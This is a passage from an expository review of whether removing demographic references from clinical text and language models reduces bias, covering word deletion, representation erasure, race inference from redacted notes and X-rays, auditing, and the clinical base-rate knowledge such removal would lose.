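
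The researchers deleted the highest-ranked words first, until they had removed a chosen share of the total difference. They then trained one classifier on the trimmed notes to predict the patient's gender and ten others to recognise common diagnoses, and repeated the process, deleting more words each time.

| Share of the difference deleted | Gender classifier (MCC) | Diagnosis classifiers (MCC) |
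|---|---|---|
| None | above 0.9 | 0.23 to 0.67, depending on the diagnosis |
| 10% (268 words) | about 0.2 | almost unchanged |
| About 80% | about 0 | losses become noticeable for six of the ten |

Deleting the first 268 words removes most of the gender signal. Further deletion has little effect until about 80% of the difference has gone, by which point many of the notes are drastically shorter. At the heaviest trimming, most diagnosis classifiers had lost between 5% and 40% of their original score. The one for urinary tract infection had lost all of it, though it had scored only about 0.2 to start with. Urinary tract infection was the only one of the ten diagnoses with more female than male patients, and Minot and colleagues suspect that anatomy explains the loss, since these infections present differently in women and men.

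A simpler classifier, tested on 123 diagnoses, gave similar results. Deleting half of the difference hardly affected most diagnoses, and the size of the loss was unrelated to the share of women among the patients.

Light trimming looks worthwhile on these figures, but many of the words it deletes are not demographic references. "Hysterectomy" ranks high because only women's notes record one as part of the patient's own history. The drug Flomax, which doctors prescribe mostly to men with prostate trouble, ranks 11th, and "hypothyroidism", an underactive thyroid, ranks 12th because the condition is more common in women. A note about a woman with an underactive thyroid would therefore lose her diagnosis in the first round. The formula uses only frequencies, so it cannot distinguish a word for a group from the name of a disease that is common in that group.

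The diagnosis tests were also fairly easy. The ten conditions included diabetes, high blood pressure and heart failure, and hospital notes often name such conditions or their treatments outright. A classifier can identify diabetes from the word "insulin" without using the patient's sex. Minot and colleagues did not test working out the cause of a new symptom, where the patient's sex can change how likely each explanation is.

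### Erasing the group from the model

Representation erasure avoids the problem of lists because it acts on the model's internal numbers. One version uses an *adversary*, a second network that predicts the patient's group from those numbers. Training adjusts the adversary to predict the group more accurately, while adjusting the main model to predict missing words well and make the adversary fail. If this works, the main model's numbers are useful for reading notes but contain little information about the group.

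In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained a BERT model on MIMIC-III notes with an adversary for gender. They then used the model for 57 prediction tasks, such as whether a patient would die in hospital or had a particular disease, and counted the tasks with a statistically significant gap between men and women.

| Gap between men and women in | Tasks with a gap before | Tasks with a gap after |
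|---|---|---|
| share of sick patients the model finds | 13 | 9 |
| share of all patients the model flags | 25 | 25 |
| share of healthy patients the model clears | 20 | 20 |

Overall accuracy and the gaps both barely changed. Zhang and colleagues judged the improvement too small for medical use, and adversaries for ethnicity, language and insurance gave similar results. The second row suggests that the erasure was incomplete, because removing every trace of gender from the model's numbers should have brought the shares of men and women flagged closer together. However, the classifiers also received each patient's age and severity scores, which may differ by gender and could have kept the shares apart. A new classifier could also still extract information about the patient's group from the model after the erasure.

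A more optimistic result comes from Xie, Hassanpour and Vosoughi (2024), in *Addressing Healthcare-related Racial and LGBTQ+ Biases in Pretrained Language Models*, who reported that they had reduced bias without compromising performance. They compared three methods:

- *SentenceDebias* finds the main directions along which biased associations show up in a model's numbers and subtracts them, much like the formula for h′ given earlier.
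- *Iterative nullspace projection* trains a simple classifier to detect the unwanted information, removes the direction on which the classifier relied, and repeats the process with a new classifier.
- *Dropout* gives the model extra training during which a program randomly switches off parts of it.

SentenceDebias did best, improving 51 of 60 bias scores. The researchers then tested four biomedical models on three tasks: answering questions about research abstracts, classifying sentences about cancer, and finding the names of drugs and diseases. In 24 of the 36 comparisons, the treated model lost less than one percentage point. The biggest loss was 3.5 points, on the questions about abstracts.

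The measure of bias is the weak point. Xie and colleagues listed diseases stereotypically associated with African Americans, including sickle cell anaemia. A model counts as unbiased if it is as likely to assign an African American patient a disease from this list as one from a list of other diseases. To score perfectly, a model would have to lose a true and useful base rate along with the false stereotypes. This may be why models trained on biomedical text generally looked more biased than general ones, although Xie and colleagues suspect that the specialised text amplifies stereotypes. They acknowledge that some of the associations are medically necessary and leave it to clinicians to decide which. Their three tasks could not have shown whether such an association was lost, because none involves judging how likely a disease is in a particular patient.

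Iterative nullspace projection did harm when Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024) tried it on tasks involving patient outcomes in *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*. They started with a very small BERT model trained on abstracts of clinical trials. They picked the 2,500 disease and drug names that the model placed closest to "she" and the 2,500 closest to "he", then removed the difference between the two sets in 35 rounds. This reduced a simple classifier's accuracy in telling the sets apart from 93% to 37%.

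The erased model was worse than the ordinary medical model at predicting which patients would return unexpectedly to intensive care and how long patients would stay in hospital. It predicted length of stay even less well than a model with no medical training. The predictors received the patients' demographic details separately, so the erased model probably did worse because erasure had damaged the meanings of disease and drug names.

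What happened after the erasure may help explain why the two results differ. Agmon and colleagues froze the altered model, so it could not relearn what it had lost. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned every part of their models on each task, which may have let them relearn some of what was erased, including some of the bias. Their study measured bias before this fine-tuning and accuracy after it, so it doesn't establish that any one model was both less biased and as accurate as before.

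Agmon and colleagues preferred to keep gender information and try to improve it with their model, TeDi-BERT. Clinical trials excluded or under-represented women for decades, but more recent trials include more of them. TeDi-BERT also has an adversary, but this one is trained to classify whether an abstract dates from 2010–2013 or from 2016–2018. As the main model learns to defeat the adversary, its representations of older research become more like those of newer research.

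| Task | Patients | Ordinary medical model | TeDi-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to intensive care (AUC, higher is better) | Women | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| | Men | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Length of stay (average error in days, lower is better) | Women | 4.62 | 4.56 |
| | Men | 4.60 | 4.54 |

The gains are statistically significant but small, at 0.06 of a day, or less than an hour and a half. TeDi-BERT improved predictions equally for women and men, so the gap between them did not change to two decimal places. Part of the improvement may not come from including women, since newer trials differ from older ones in many other ways, and Agmon and colleagues attribute the gains for men to better trials. Even so, predictions for women were better with a model that kept information about gender than with one from which it had been erased.

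### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published the most direct test of corpus scrubbing, which would be to pretrain the same model twice on a medical corpus, once with demographic references and once without, and measure both bias and accuracy. Ive and colleagues changed only the notes used for fine-tuning. Schaefer and Roberts changed the text for an earlier stage of training, but they changed only pronouns for occupations and measured only pronouns.

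Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, trained three kinds of model from scratch on each of three collections of text, one medical and two general, with 89 billion tokens in each. They had the models continue sentences about people of different genders and ethnic groups, and compared the tone of the results with Wikipedia's. Models trained on the medical text showed no significant shift in tone for either gender and generally wrote more neutrally about ethnic groups, while those trained on FineWeb, a general web collection, tended to be more positive about every group. The choice of training text therefore affects how a model writes about groups. But the collections differed in many ways, and the researchers did not remove demographic references from any of them, so the study does not test removal directly.

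Adding a scrubbed copy of the medical collection to this design would supply the missing comparison. This would not be very expensive, because each model was small enough to train on four graphics processors. It could also help settle whether bias comes from the text at all. If Soetan is right that bias arises mostly inside the model, the model trained on scrubbed text should be nearly as biased as the one trained on the original.

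### Can the knowledge be put back?

Experiments on other kinds of knowledge give some idea of how long the effects of corpus scrubbing might last. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers) on text without dangerous biology, then tried to teach them the missing material. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of that material, whereas safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

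Rathi and Radford removed medicine itself from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They replaced each medical token with a marker and trained models of several sizes on the resulting text. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on medical exam questions but lost only a little skill in biology. A model trained on the full text could predict medical writing equally well with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, that fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models, which suggests that filtering would remove knowledge more thoroughly from commercial models, which are far larger.

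They also compared filtering with a method that scrambles a trained model's internal representations of a subject. The scrambled model regained its medical knowledge with about a thirteenth of the retraining that the token-filtered model needed. Representation erasure works differently but also alters a model that has already learned the associations, so it may be similarly easy to undo.

These results concern whole fields of knowledge. Teaching a model a single fact that was removed from its training data, such as who is most at risk of sickle cell disease, should take much less training than teaching it medicine. But a hospital would have to know which facts were missing and restore a great many of them one by one.

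The alternative is to supply the knowledge with each question. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the missing biology when it appeared in the prompt, for instance in search results. A hospital might attach a table of disease rates by age, sex and ancestry to every case. However, the filtered models had lost only one specialised topic and still had the ordinary vocabulary of biology. A model trained without the words "woman", "Black" and "elderly" might not be able to connect the table with the patient.

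When given questions containing medical words, Rathi and Radford's filtered models repeated the words but almost always misused them, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Rathi and Radford also tried a milder filter, which leaves the chosen words in the text but never trains the model to predict them. If a developer applied it to demographic references, the model could still learn what "African American" means from how the term affects the text around it. But it would also still learn to predict "sickle cell" or "non-compliant" after "African American", the links that scrubbing is supposed to prevent.

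## Can a model infer the group after the words are gone?

Deleting the words for race or sex hides a patient's group only if nothing else in the text reveals it. Adam and colleagues tested this on nursing notes for roughly 28,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and 30,000 at Columbia University Medical Center in New York, who had all described themselves as Black or White. The researchers deleted "Black", "African", "African-American", "Creole", "White" and "Caucasian". In the New York notes, they also deleted area codes and place names that hinted at race. They then trained classifiers to predict each patient's race from the remaining text.

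The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. The AUC stayed above 0.7 for every type of patient the researchers checked, including newborns in intensive care and people with diabetes. When they also deleted the 25 most predictive words for each race, the Boston AUC fell only to 0.73. The remaining signal must be spread over many weak clues, so deleting more words would probably reduce it only slowly.

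Doctors, unlike models, could not reliably infer race from redacted notes. Adam and colleagues showed 42 physicians ten redacted notes each, half of them about Black patients, and the physicians named the right race 54% of the time. The physicians said about three quarters of their answers were complete guesses. The researchers conclude that a doctor supervising a model could not tell whether it was relying on race.

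However, the survey does not compare doctors and models fairly. The researchers chose four notes that a model had classified correctly, four it had misclassified and two for which its prediction was uncertain, so the model would have scored about 50% on the same ten notes. The best classifier also combined all of a patient's notes, whereas the physicians judged single ones.

### What the remaining clues are

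Some of the clues are clinically justified. "Sickle", "asthma" and "hypertension" pointed to Black patients, who have higher rates of these conditions. The strongest clue in Boston was "Mongolian", presumably from Mongolian spots, which are harmless bluish birthmarks common on babies with darker skin. Nurses have good reason to record them because they can look like bruises. Deleting these words would hide race better but also remove diagnoses and findings.

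Other clues, such as the mentions of bruising and redness that pointed to White patients, may be signs of missed care. Notes about White patients also discussed anxiety more, a condition that doctors underdiagnose in Black patients. Adam and colleagues caution that their analysis can't establish that nurses overlooked anything. If they did, the clue in a Black patient's record is a missing word, which a program can't delete. The program could only remove the difference by deleting mentions of bruising from White patients' notes, which would make those records just as incomplete.

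A third group of clues reflects the writer's attitude. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. In Boston, "very difficult" appeared in the notes of 4.9% of Black patients and 3.9% of White patients. Some uses of "difficult" are clinical. A "difficult stick," for example, is a patient whose veins are hard to find, and that phrase was also more common for Black patients. Praise had the opposite effect, as adding a sentence that called a family "loving and caring" to a note about a Black patient changed one model's prediction to White. A hospital would lose little by deleting such remarks, but they are too rare for their deletion to hide race.

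The notes also mention religion, language and family. "Baptist" and "Bible" pointed to Black patients, and "Russian" and "kosher" to White ones. A broader list of words to remove would catch some of these, but it would be less likely to include "husband", which appeared in the notes of 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women. So "husband" in the invented emergency note is a strong clue to sex and a faint clue to race.

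### How bias passes through the clues

A model that can infer race might still ignore it. Adam and colleagues ran a simulation to see what happens when using race helps a model fit its training data. They took the Boston notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly assigned half the patients an imaginary condition that called for treatment. They then simulated biased doctors who treated, for example, 80% of the eligible White patients but only 70% of the eligible Black ones, and trained a classifier to predict treatment from the redacted notes and whether the patient had the condition. When the doctors' treatment rates for the two groups differed by 10 percentage points, the classifier's recommendation rates differed by about 3, and when the doctors' rates differed by 30 points, the gap in recommendations grew to nearly 10.

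A short calculation explains these numbers. Suppose doctors treat a share t of eligible White patients and t − d of eligible Black patients. Let p be the probability, judged from the notes, that a particular patient is Black. Because the simulation assigned the condition and the treatment without regard to anything else in the notes, the best prediction for an eligible patient is a weighted average of the two rates:

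p(t − d) + (1 − p)t = t − dp

If the average of p is p_B among Black patients and p_W among White patients, the average predictions are t − dp_B and t − dp_W. Subtracting one from the other gives

gap in recommendations = d × (p_B − p_W)

If a model can infer race perfectly from the notes, p_B is 1, p_W is 0 and the full bias remains. The gap disappears if the notes contain no information about race, because the averages p_B and p_W are then equal.

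The formula predicts that the same fraction of the bias passes through however large the bias is. The results fit, since 3 out of 10 and nearly 10 out of 30 are both about a third. In two equal groups, a difference of 0.3 means that the classifier in effect gave Black patients an average probability of 65% of being Black and White patients 35%. The race classifier's AUC of 0.83 implies about the same averages, if its probabilities were calibrated and its scores followed bell curves.

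| What the model can tell about race | White patients recommended treatment | Black patients recommended treatment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (race stated) | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Something (redacted notes) | 76.5% | 73.5% | 3 points |
| Nothing | 75% | 75% | 0 points |

The average over both groups is 75% in every row. Hiding race from the model therefore spreads the simulated doctors' undertreatment over both groups without reducing it overall.

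The formula applies to predicted probabilities, and a hospital that converts them into yes-or-no advice can shrink the gap or greatly enlarge it. With the treatment rates in the table, treating everyone with a predicted probability above 50% would include all eligible patients. Treating only those above 75% would exclude everyone whose notes suggested they were more likely to be Black than White. If the notes suggested the wrong race for a quarter of each group, 75% of White patients and 25% of Black patients would get treatment, turning a 10-point bias into a 50-point gap.

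### Sex, language and X-rays

Models can infer sex more accurately than race after the explicit references are removed. On notes that Minot and colleagues had stripped of gendered words, BERT identified sex with a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.88, or about 94% correct if the two groups are equal in size. A model that treated such guesses as certain would keep nearly nine tenths of any bias. ClinicalBERT's MCC was only 0.56 in the same test, or about 78% correct, so how well sex can be inferred depends on the model as well as the text.

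In French, adjectives and participles also show gender. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) had models guess patients' gender from French medical reports and found that they relied mainly on these grammatical markers and much less on facts about the patients' lives. Bias scores fell substantially only when the researchers neutralised the grammar. This is encouraging for removal, although removing pronouns alone would not be enough.

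A model can sometimes infer the group from the language a question is written in, a clue that no list of words can remove. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that a commercial model gave different triage advice for the same clinical content depending on the language of the question, because it inferred where the patient lived.

Newer medical models also read images, which deleting words doesn't change. In *Reading Race* (2021), Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained models to recognise self-reported race from scans, which radiologists can't do. On chest X-rays, the AUC for Black patients was between 0.97 and 0.99, and it hardly fell when the researchers tested the models on patients from other hospitals. The paper appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022 with Judy Gichoya as first author.

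The researchers tried to identify what the models used to predict race. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses with an AUC of 0.61 or below. When the researchers dimmed the brightest parts of the image to hide differences in bone density, the AUC was still 0.94 or higher. Models often predicted race nearly as well from one ninth of the image as from all of it. They could also recognise race in images filtered so heavily that the radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that attempts to make such models "colorblind" are unlikely to succeed.

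*An investigation into the causes of race bias* studied models that outline the heart on MRI scans and found that the clues to race lay mostly outside the heart. When the researchers cropped the images tightly, a classifier could recognise race only slightly better than chance. Training the outlining models on cropped images reduced their racial bias but did not eliminate it.

### Do models use what they can detect?

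Banerjee and colleagues also examined a model trained only to find disease on chest X-rays. They froze its weights and trained a new final layer to predict race, which reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. They took this as a sign that disease models are likely to learn race and use it in their decisions.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, showed that the test can't establish that a disease model relies on race. They applied it to a disease model and to a model trained on everyday photographs, which had never processed an X-ray, and both gave an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67. Race can be recovered from the numbers produced by almost any processing of the image, whether or not the model uses it to detect disease.

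Glocker and colleagues then looked for signs that the models used race. When they balanced the test patients for race, age and disease rates, most of the racial gap in recognising healthy X-rays disappeared, so that part of the gap had apparently come from differences between the patients. The models were still worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients, but the researchers found no strong evidence that the models used race to detect it.

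Whether a model uses the signal seems to depend on whether the signal helps it fit its training data. In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) derive the same weighted average for images. They also deliberately labelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, for 11 combinations of image collection and group. Where a classifier's AUC for telling the groups apart was below 0.9, the false labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, accuracy fell mainly for the mislabelled group. Models trained on the false labels also encoded more information about the group where more was available, but models trained on the original labels did not.

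Real data show a similar but less clear pattern. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 chest X-ray models and found that those which encoded more about a patient's group generally had larger gaps between groups in missed diagnoses. The correlation was 0.71 for race in models detecting fluid around the lungs. This doesn't prove that the encoding caused the gaps. But models that encoded less were also often the fairest at new hospitals, and that finding is some of the best evidence for removal.

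In text, the result seems to depend on the task. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that reads pathology reports to identify where a cancer began. Of the 50 internal features most useful for that task, 12 were also among the 50 most useful for predicting race. Deleting all 12 lowered accuracy by 0.07% and barely changed the differences between racial groups. Race probably adds little to a report that describes the tissue in detail. But the differences were large to begin with, and the researchers suspect that information about race is spread thinly over many features, where their method would miss it.

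Most of these classifiers had learned from labelled examples of each group. A general language model isn't trained this way, but it may have learned to associate other details with a group during pretraining. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) looked inside Gemma 2, a small model from Google, and found a feature that responds to "Black" and "African-American". In hospital discharge summaries, the feature also responded to mentions of prison, gunshot wounds and cocaine use. Removing the race words from a patient's record would leave those mentions in place, and they would activate a stereotype even when the patient was White.

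Such inferences can also be poor. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's Claude was asked to guess people's race from their posts, it recognised nearly all the White authors but did no better than chance on everyone else. It was right 79% of the time, the same score as always answering "White". A hospital record contains much more information than a post, so this is weak evidence about medicine.

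A model can also give biased advice without inferring the patient's group. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' descriptions of their symptoms in different ways and compared the advice of five models with that of physicians. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original descriptions, but its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the style was more emotional or colloquial, more than when the researchers swapped or removed gender. The physicians' advice changed far less. The researchers did not test whether particular groups write in these styles. If they do, the model's advice will differ between groups even if it never represents anyone's group.

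### What partial removal achieves

The simulation supports a more favourable view of removal, although these findings are often taken to show that it doesn't work. The model would have reproduced the whole bias if race had been stated, but it reproduced about a third when race was redacted, so deleting six terms prevented roughly two thirds of it. Adam and colleagues rightly stress that redaction is not enough to hide race, but it can still be worth doing for the bias it prevents.

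Removing demographic references helps less the better the remaining clues identify the group. It helps more for race in nursing notes than for sex, and least for X-rays. The benefit also depends on the cut-off a hospital uses, since a badly chosen one can turn a small leak of group information into a large gap between groups.

The same calculation applies to useful associations. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 4% of one group and 1% of another, if a third of the difference remains, the average predictions become 3% and 2% instead of 2.5% for everyone. Partial removal therefore keeps part of the clinical knowledge and part of the bias, and it can't separate them because both depend on the same clues to the group.

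Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, prove a related result about erasing group information from a model's internal representations. If future patients resemble the training data, erasing information the model would have used makes its predictions worse. That loss is worth accepting only if the information was misleading. In the simulation, redaction makes the model worse at predicting what the biased doctors did but better at predicting who needs treatment. A hospital that checks a redacted model against its own past decisions will see only the first effect, and may reject a model that is fairer to its patients.

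### Checking a model without the labels

Because some bias survives, someone has to measure it, which requires knowing each patient's group. Adam and colleagues call for continuous audits before and after a model goes into use. Nobody can carry out these audits if a hospital has deleted race and sex from its records altogether.

A model trained on a redacted corpus may still respond to clues to a patient's group, such as "sickle" or "Baptist", even if it doesn't respond to the word "Black". Swap experiments, which change only the group named in a case, can't detect this because redaction makes the two versions identical. An auditor has to compare the model's outputs for real patients whose group is on record.

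An auditor could try to infer the missing labels, but errors in those labels make bias look smaller than it is. Suppose a model recommends treatment 10 percentage points less often for Black patients than for White patients. If the two groups are the same size and the auditor guesses race correctly for 75% of each, then 75% of the patients labelled Black are Black, and so are 25% of those labelled White. The auditor would therefore measure a gap of only 5 points.

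The simplest solution is to hide the label from the model and keep it for the auditor. The public database of Boston hospital notes already stores race and sex in separate tables, and Soetan joined these to the notes by patient and admission number to audit ClinicalBERT. Similarly, in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) withheld each patient's recorded race from a model that summarises hospital stays. They used the label only to train the model against revealing race and to test the result.

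The test showed that the training had only partly worked. A classifier could no longer predict race much better than chance from the model's internal numbers for the last token of the input, but it still did substantially better than chance when it used the average of the numbers for all the tokens. The developers needed the race labels to check either result.

Keeping the demographic labels solves the problem for input blinding, because a hospital usually knows its patients' demographics. It helps less with corpus scrubbing, because web pages and textbooks don't come with separate demographic records for the people they describe. The developer of a scrubbed model would have to test it on hospital records instead.

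Even with perfect labels, an audit that only compares groups can miss bias that removal has spread across them. Jones and colleagues point out that when a model can't tell the groups apart, bad training data harm everyone about equally, so measures of group fairness detect nothing. In the last row of the table above, the gap is zero, yet both groups receive less treatment than the White patients originally did. To detect that, an auditor needs an independent standard of who should have been treated, such as a new review of the cases by a panel of doctors.

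## Which clinical knowledge would be lost?

How much harm removal does depends on which associations a model loses and whether anything else in the record can replace them.

### Age, sex and pregnancy

Age would probably be the most serious loss. A fever in a two-week-old baby is an emergency, because newborns can have a dangerous infection with few other signs, whereas a seven-year-old with the same temperature usually has a passing virus. A new headache and a tender scalp at 75 suggest giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness and hardly ever occurs before 50. Past illnesses and laboratory results give a rough idea of a patient's age, but no measurement fully replaces it.

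Sex matters partly because organs differ. Sudden pain low in the abdomen can come from a twisted ovary, and sudden pain in the groin can come from a twisted testicle. Both need surgery within hours. The words "man" and "woman" are useful here only because they usually indicate which of these organs a patient has. They mislead when the patient is a transgender man who still has ovaries, or a woman who has had hers removed.

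Other sex differences are matters of degree. In official US survey figures that Chen and colleagues collected for *Cross-Care*, 4.0% of men and 2.1% of women have had a heart attack, after adjustment for age. Asthma is more common in women (9.6%) than in men (5.5%). Chest pain is the most common sign of a heart attack in both sexes, but women are more likely than men to also have nausea, breathlessness or pain in the back or jaw. Hiding a woman's sex could keep the model from dismissing her symptoms because heart attacks are less common in women, but it could also keep the model from giving the less typical symptoms the extra weight they deserve.

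Pregnancy is a medical condition more than a demographic group, so a developer could leave the word in the training data. The warning "avoid valproate in pregnancy" would then remain. Valproate is an epilepsy drug that causes birth defects in about one in nine babies exposed to it in the womb. The danger is that a patient record with demographic details removed gives no reason to ask about pregnancy if it doesn't already mention it, perhaps because the patient doesn't yet know.

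### Ancestry and genes

British regulators have restricted valproate because of these risks. In the UK guideline *HLA genotype testing for carbamazepine, oxcarbazepine and eslicarbazepine*, Galloway, Dello Russo and colleagues (2026) expect that doctors may now prescribe more carbamazepine, an older drug for epilepsy, bipolar disorder and facial nerve pain. Carbamazepine occasionally causes Stevens–Johnson syndrome, in which patches of skin come off, or a more extensive form called toxic epidermal necrolysis. Stevens–Johnson syndrome kills up to 5% of patients, and toxic epidermal necrolysis kills more than 30%. The risk of these reactions varies greatly with ancestry, mostly because of a gene.

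| Condition | How often it occurs | Gene that carries the information |
|---|---|---|
| Severe skin reaction to carbamazepine | 1 in 400 Han Chinese patients who take it, 1 in 20,000 Europeans | HLA-B\*15:02, a variant of an immune gene |
| Sickle cell disease | About 1 in 365 Black newborns in the US, 1 in 16,300 Hispanic newborns | Variants of a haemoglobin gene |
| High inherited risk of breast and ovarian cancer | About 1 in 40 Ashkenazi Jews, roughly 1 in 400 people in general | Harmful variants of BRCA1 or BRCA2 |
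| Raised inherited risk of kidney disease | About 1 in 8 African Americans, almost nobody without recent African ancestors | Two risk variants of APOL1 |

The carbamazepine figures come from Galloway and colleagues, and the others are standard estimates.

A model without these associations might fail to suggest a BRCA test to a healthy Ashkenazi woman whose family history gives no warning because she has few female relatives. It might attribute a Black patient's kidney failure to high blood pressure when APOL1 variants are the main cause. It would be most likely to miss sickle cell disease when the record doesn't mention earlier attacks of pain.

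The group label is often a poor guide even when the association is real. Sickle cell disease also occurs in families from Greece, Saudi Arabia and India, and a model that had learned to link the disease only with Black patients would overlook them. Most people with two APOL1 risk variants never develop kidney failure. The variants also explain only part of the racial gap in kidney disease, which affects 3.1% of Black adults and 2.0% of White adults in the survey figures. Diabetes, high blood pressure and unequal care probably explain much of the rest.

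"Asian" is an especially poor guide to carbamazepine reactions. Biswas, Murad and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of the Prevalence of the HLA-B\*15:02 Allele*, combined data on almost 300,000 people. The variant made up 8.4% of copies of the gene in Thailand, 2.1% in India and under 1% in Japan. (Everyone has two copies, so a frequency of 8.4% means about 16% of people carry the variant.) Even "Chinese" covers wide variation, from zero in a Tibetan group to 35.8% among the Bulang people of Yunnan. A model that warned all Asian patients equally would frighten many Japanese patients for little reason. To avoid this, the model would need more specific information about ancestry than most records contain.

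Whether scrubbing would delete these facts depends on which words are removed. Removing Adam and colleagues' six race terms would leave "Ashkenazi" and "Han Chinese" in the text, while a broader list meant to catch religion and nationality would remove both.

### What a positive test means

Base rates also affect how a doctor should read a test. In an invented example, a test detects 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). The disease affects 10% of people in one group, which makes up a tenth of all patients, and 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 patients, the results would be:

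| | In the group | Everyone else | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Have the disease | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Have the disease and test positive | 90 | 81 | 171 |
| Are healthy and test positive | 45 | 446 | 491 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 67% | 15% | 26% |

If a patient tests positive, a doctor or model that knows whether the patient belongs to the group should estimate a 67% chance of disease for someone in the group and 15% for anyone else. A doctor or model without that information has to estimate 26% for everyone, which is far too low for the group and too high for the rest.

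Bayes' rule gives the same answers more quickly:

odds after the test = odds before the test × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The last factor is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. In the group, a positive result raises the odds of disease from 1:9 to 18:9, a probability of 67%. For everyone else, it raises the odds from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of 15%.

Suppose doctors order a biopsy whenever the chance of disease exceeds 20%, which means they accept up to four needless biopsies for each case found. If they know who is in the group, they do 135 biopsies and find 90 cases. If they don't, they biopsy all 662 patients who tested positive and find 171 cases. Blinding therefore finds 81 more cases but adds 446 needless biopsies, or 5.5 for each extra case, which is more than the four the doctors accept. If the decision is instead about a risky treatment with a threshold of 50%, blinding leaves everyone untreated,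 including the 90 people in the group who tested positive and have the disease.

Group membership also changes what a negative result means. Someone in the group who tests negative still has a 1.2% chance of disease, slightly higher than that of an untested person outside the group.

The group matters less when the test is more accurate. With a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.9%, a positive result would mean a 99% chance of disease for a patient in the group, 91% for a patient outside it and 95% if the group is unknown. So the loss from hiding the group is greatest early in a diagnosis, when the evidence is weak.

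### When the label adds nothing

Sometimes a measurement makes the group irrelevant. Statisticians say that measurements X *screen off* the group A from the disease when

P(disease given X and A) = P(disease given X)

This means once a doctor knows X, learning the patient's group does not change the probability. For example, high blood pressure affects 32% of Black and 24% of White adults in the survey figures, but a doctor with a reliable series of readings doesn't need either number to decide whether a patient has it.

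A genotype can do the same for carbamazepine. Galloway and colleagues describe a study that tested 4,855 Han Chinese patients for HLA-B\*15:02 before treatment. The 7.7% who carried it did not receive carbamazepine. None of the 4,120 patients who took the drug had the severe skin reaction, although the past rate of 0.23% predicted about ten cases. If carriers account for nearly all reactions, that rate implies that about 3% of carriers would react (0.23 divided by 7.7). Galloway and colleagues assume that the rare European carrier faces the same risk as a carrier from Southeast Asia. If so, ancestry adds nothing once the genotype is known.

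Ancestry can still help doctors decide whom to test. The US drug label calls for testing patients whose ancestors came from populations where the variant is common, and a model can't follow that rule without knowing a patient's ancestry. Selective testing avoids many tests. Doctors would have to test about 461 Asian patients to prevent one severe reaction, but at least 20,000 Europeans, because only one European patient in 20,000 has the reaction.

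Galloway and colleagues nevertheless recommend testing every new patient regardless of ancestry, partly because patients may not know or disclose it. They also recommend testing for HLA-A\*31:01, another immune-gene variant, which is more common in Europeans and causes mostly milder reactions. Under this policy, removing demographic references would lose almost no clinical knowledge, at least for this drug. The rule mentions no group, so it would stay in the training data, and a model could apply it to a record without demographic details.

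Ancestry may still help predict a patient's risk after a genetic test. In *HLA-B\*15:21 and carbamazepine-induced Stevens-Johnson syndrome*, Jaruthamsophon, Tipmanee and colleagues (2017) describe a Thai patient who tested negative for HLA-B\*15:02, took carbamazepine and developed the syndrome. The patient carried HLA-B\*15:21, a closely related variant that is also found mainly in Southeast Asia. A negative test for HLA-B\*15:02 may therefore be a little less reassuring for a Thai patient than for a Swedish one.

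The larger problem is that doctors usually don't have the genotype when they need it. They are most likely to have it for sickle cell disease, because every US state has screened newborns for it since 2006. But older patients and immigrants may never have been tested, and an emergency department may not have the result. Most people with a harmful BRCA variant don't know they carry it, and few doctors outside kidney clinics test for APOL1.

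No single gene could replace demographic group as a predictor of asthma or heart disease, because much of the difference between groups comes from smoking, housing, pollution and work. In principle, measuring those exposures would account for more of race's predictive value than any genetic test, but hospital records seldom describe them in detail.

### How much do models know to begin with?

Removing demographic references can only lose knowledge that a model would otherwise have learned, and models seem to learn little about how common diseases are in different groups. For the 15 diseases with official US rates, the small models in *Cross-Care* ranked groups in an order almost unrelated to the real one, and widely used models such as Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen did no better. On a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (the same order), their median score was −0.05 and the best was 0.33. Further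 training on medical text did not make the rankings more accurate.

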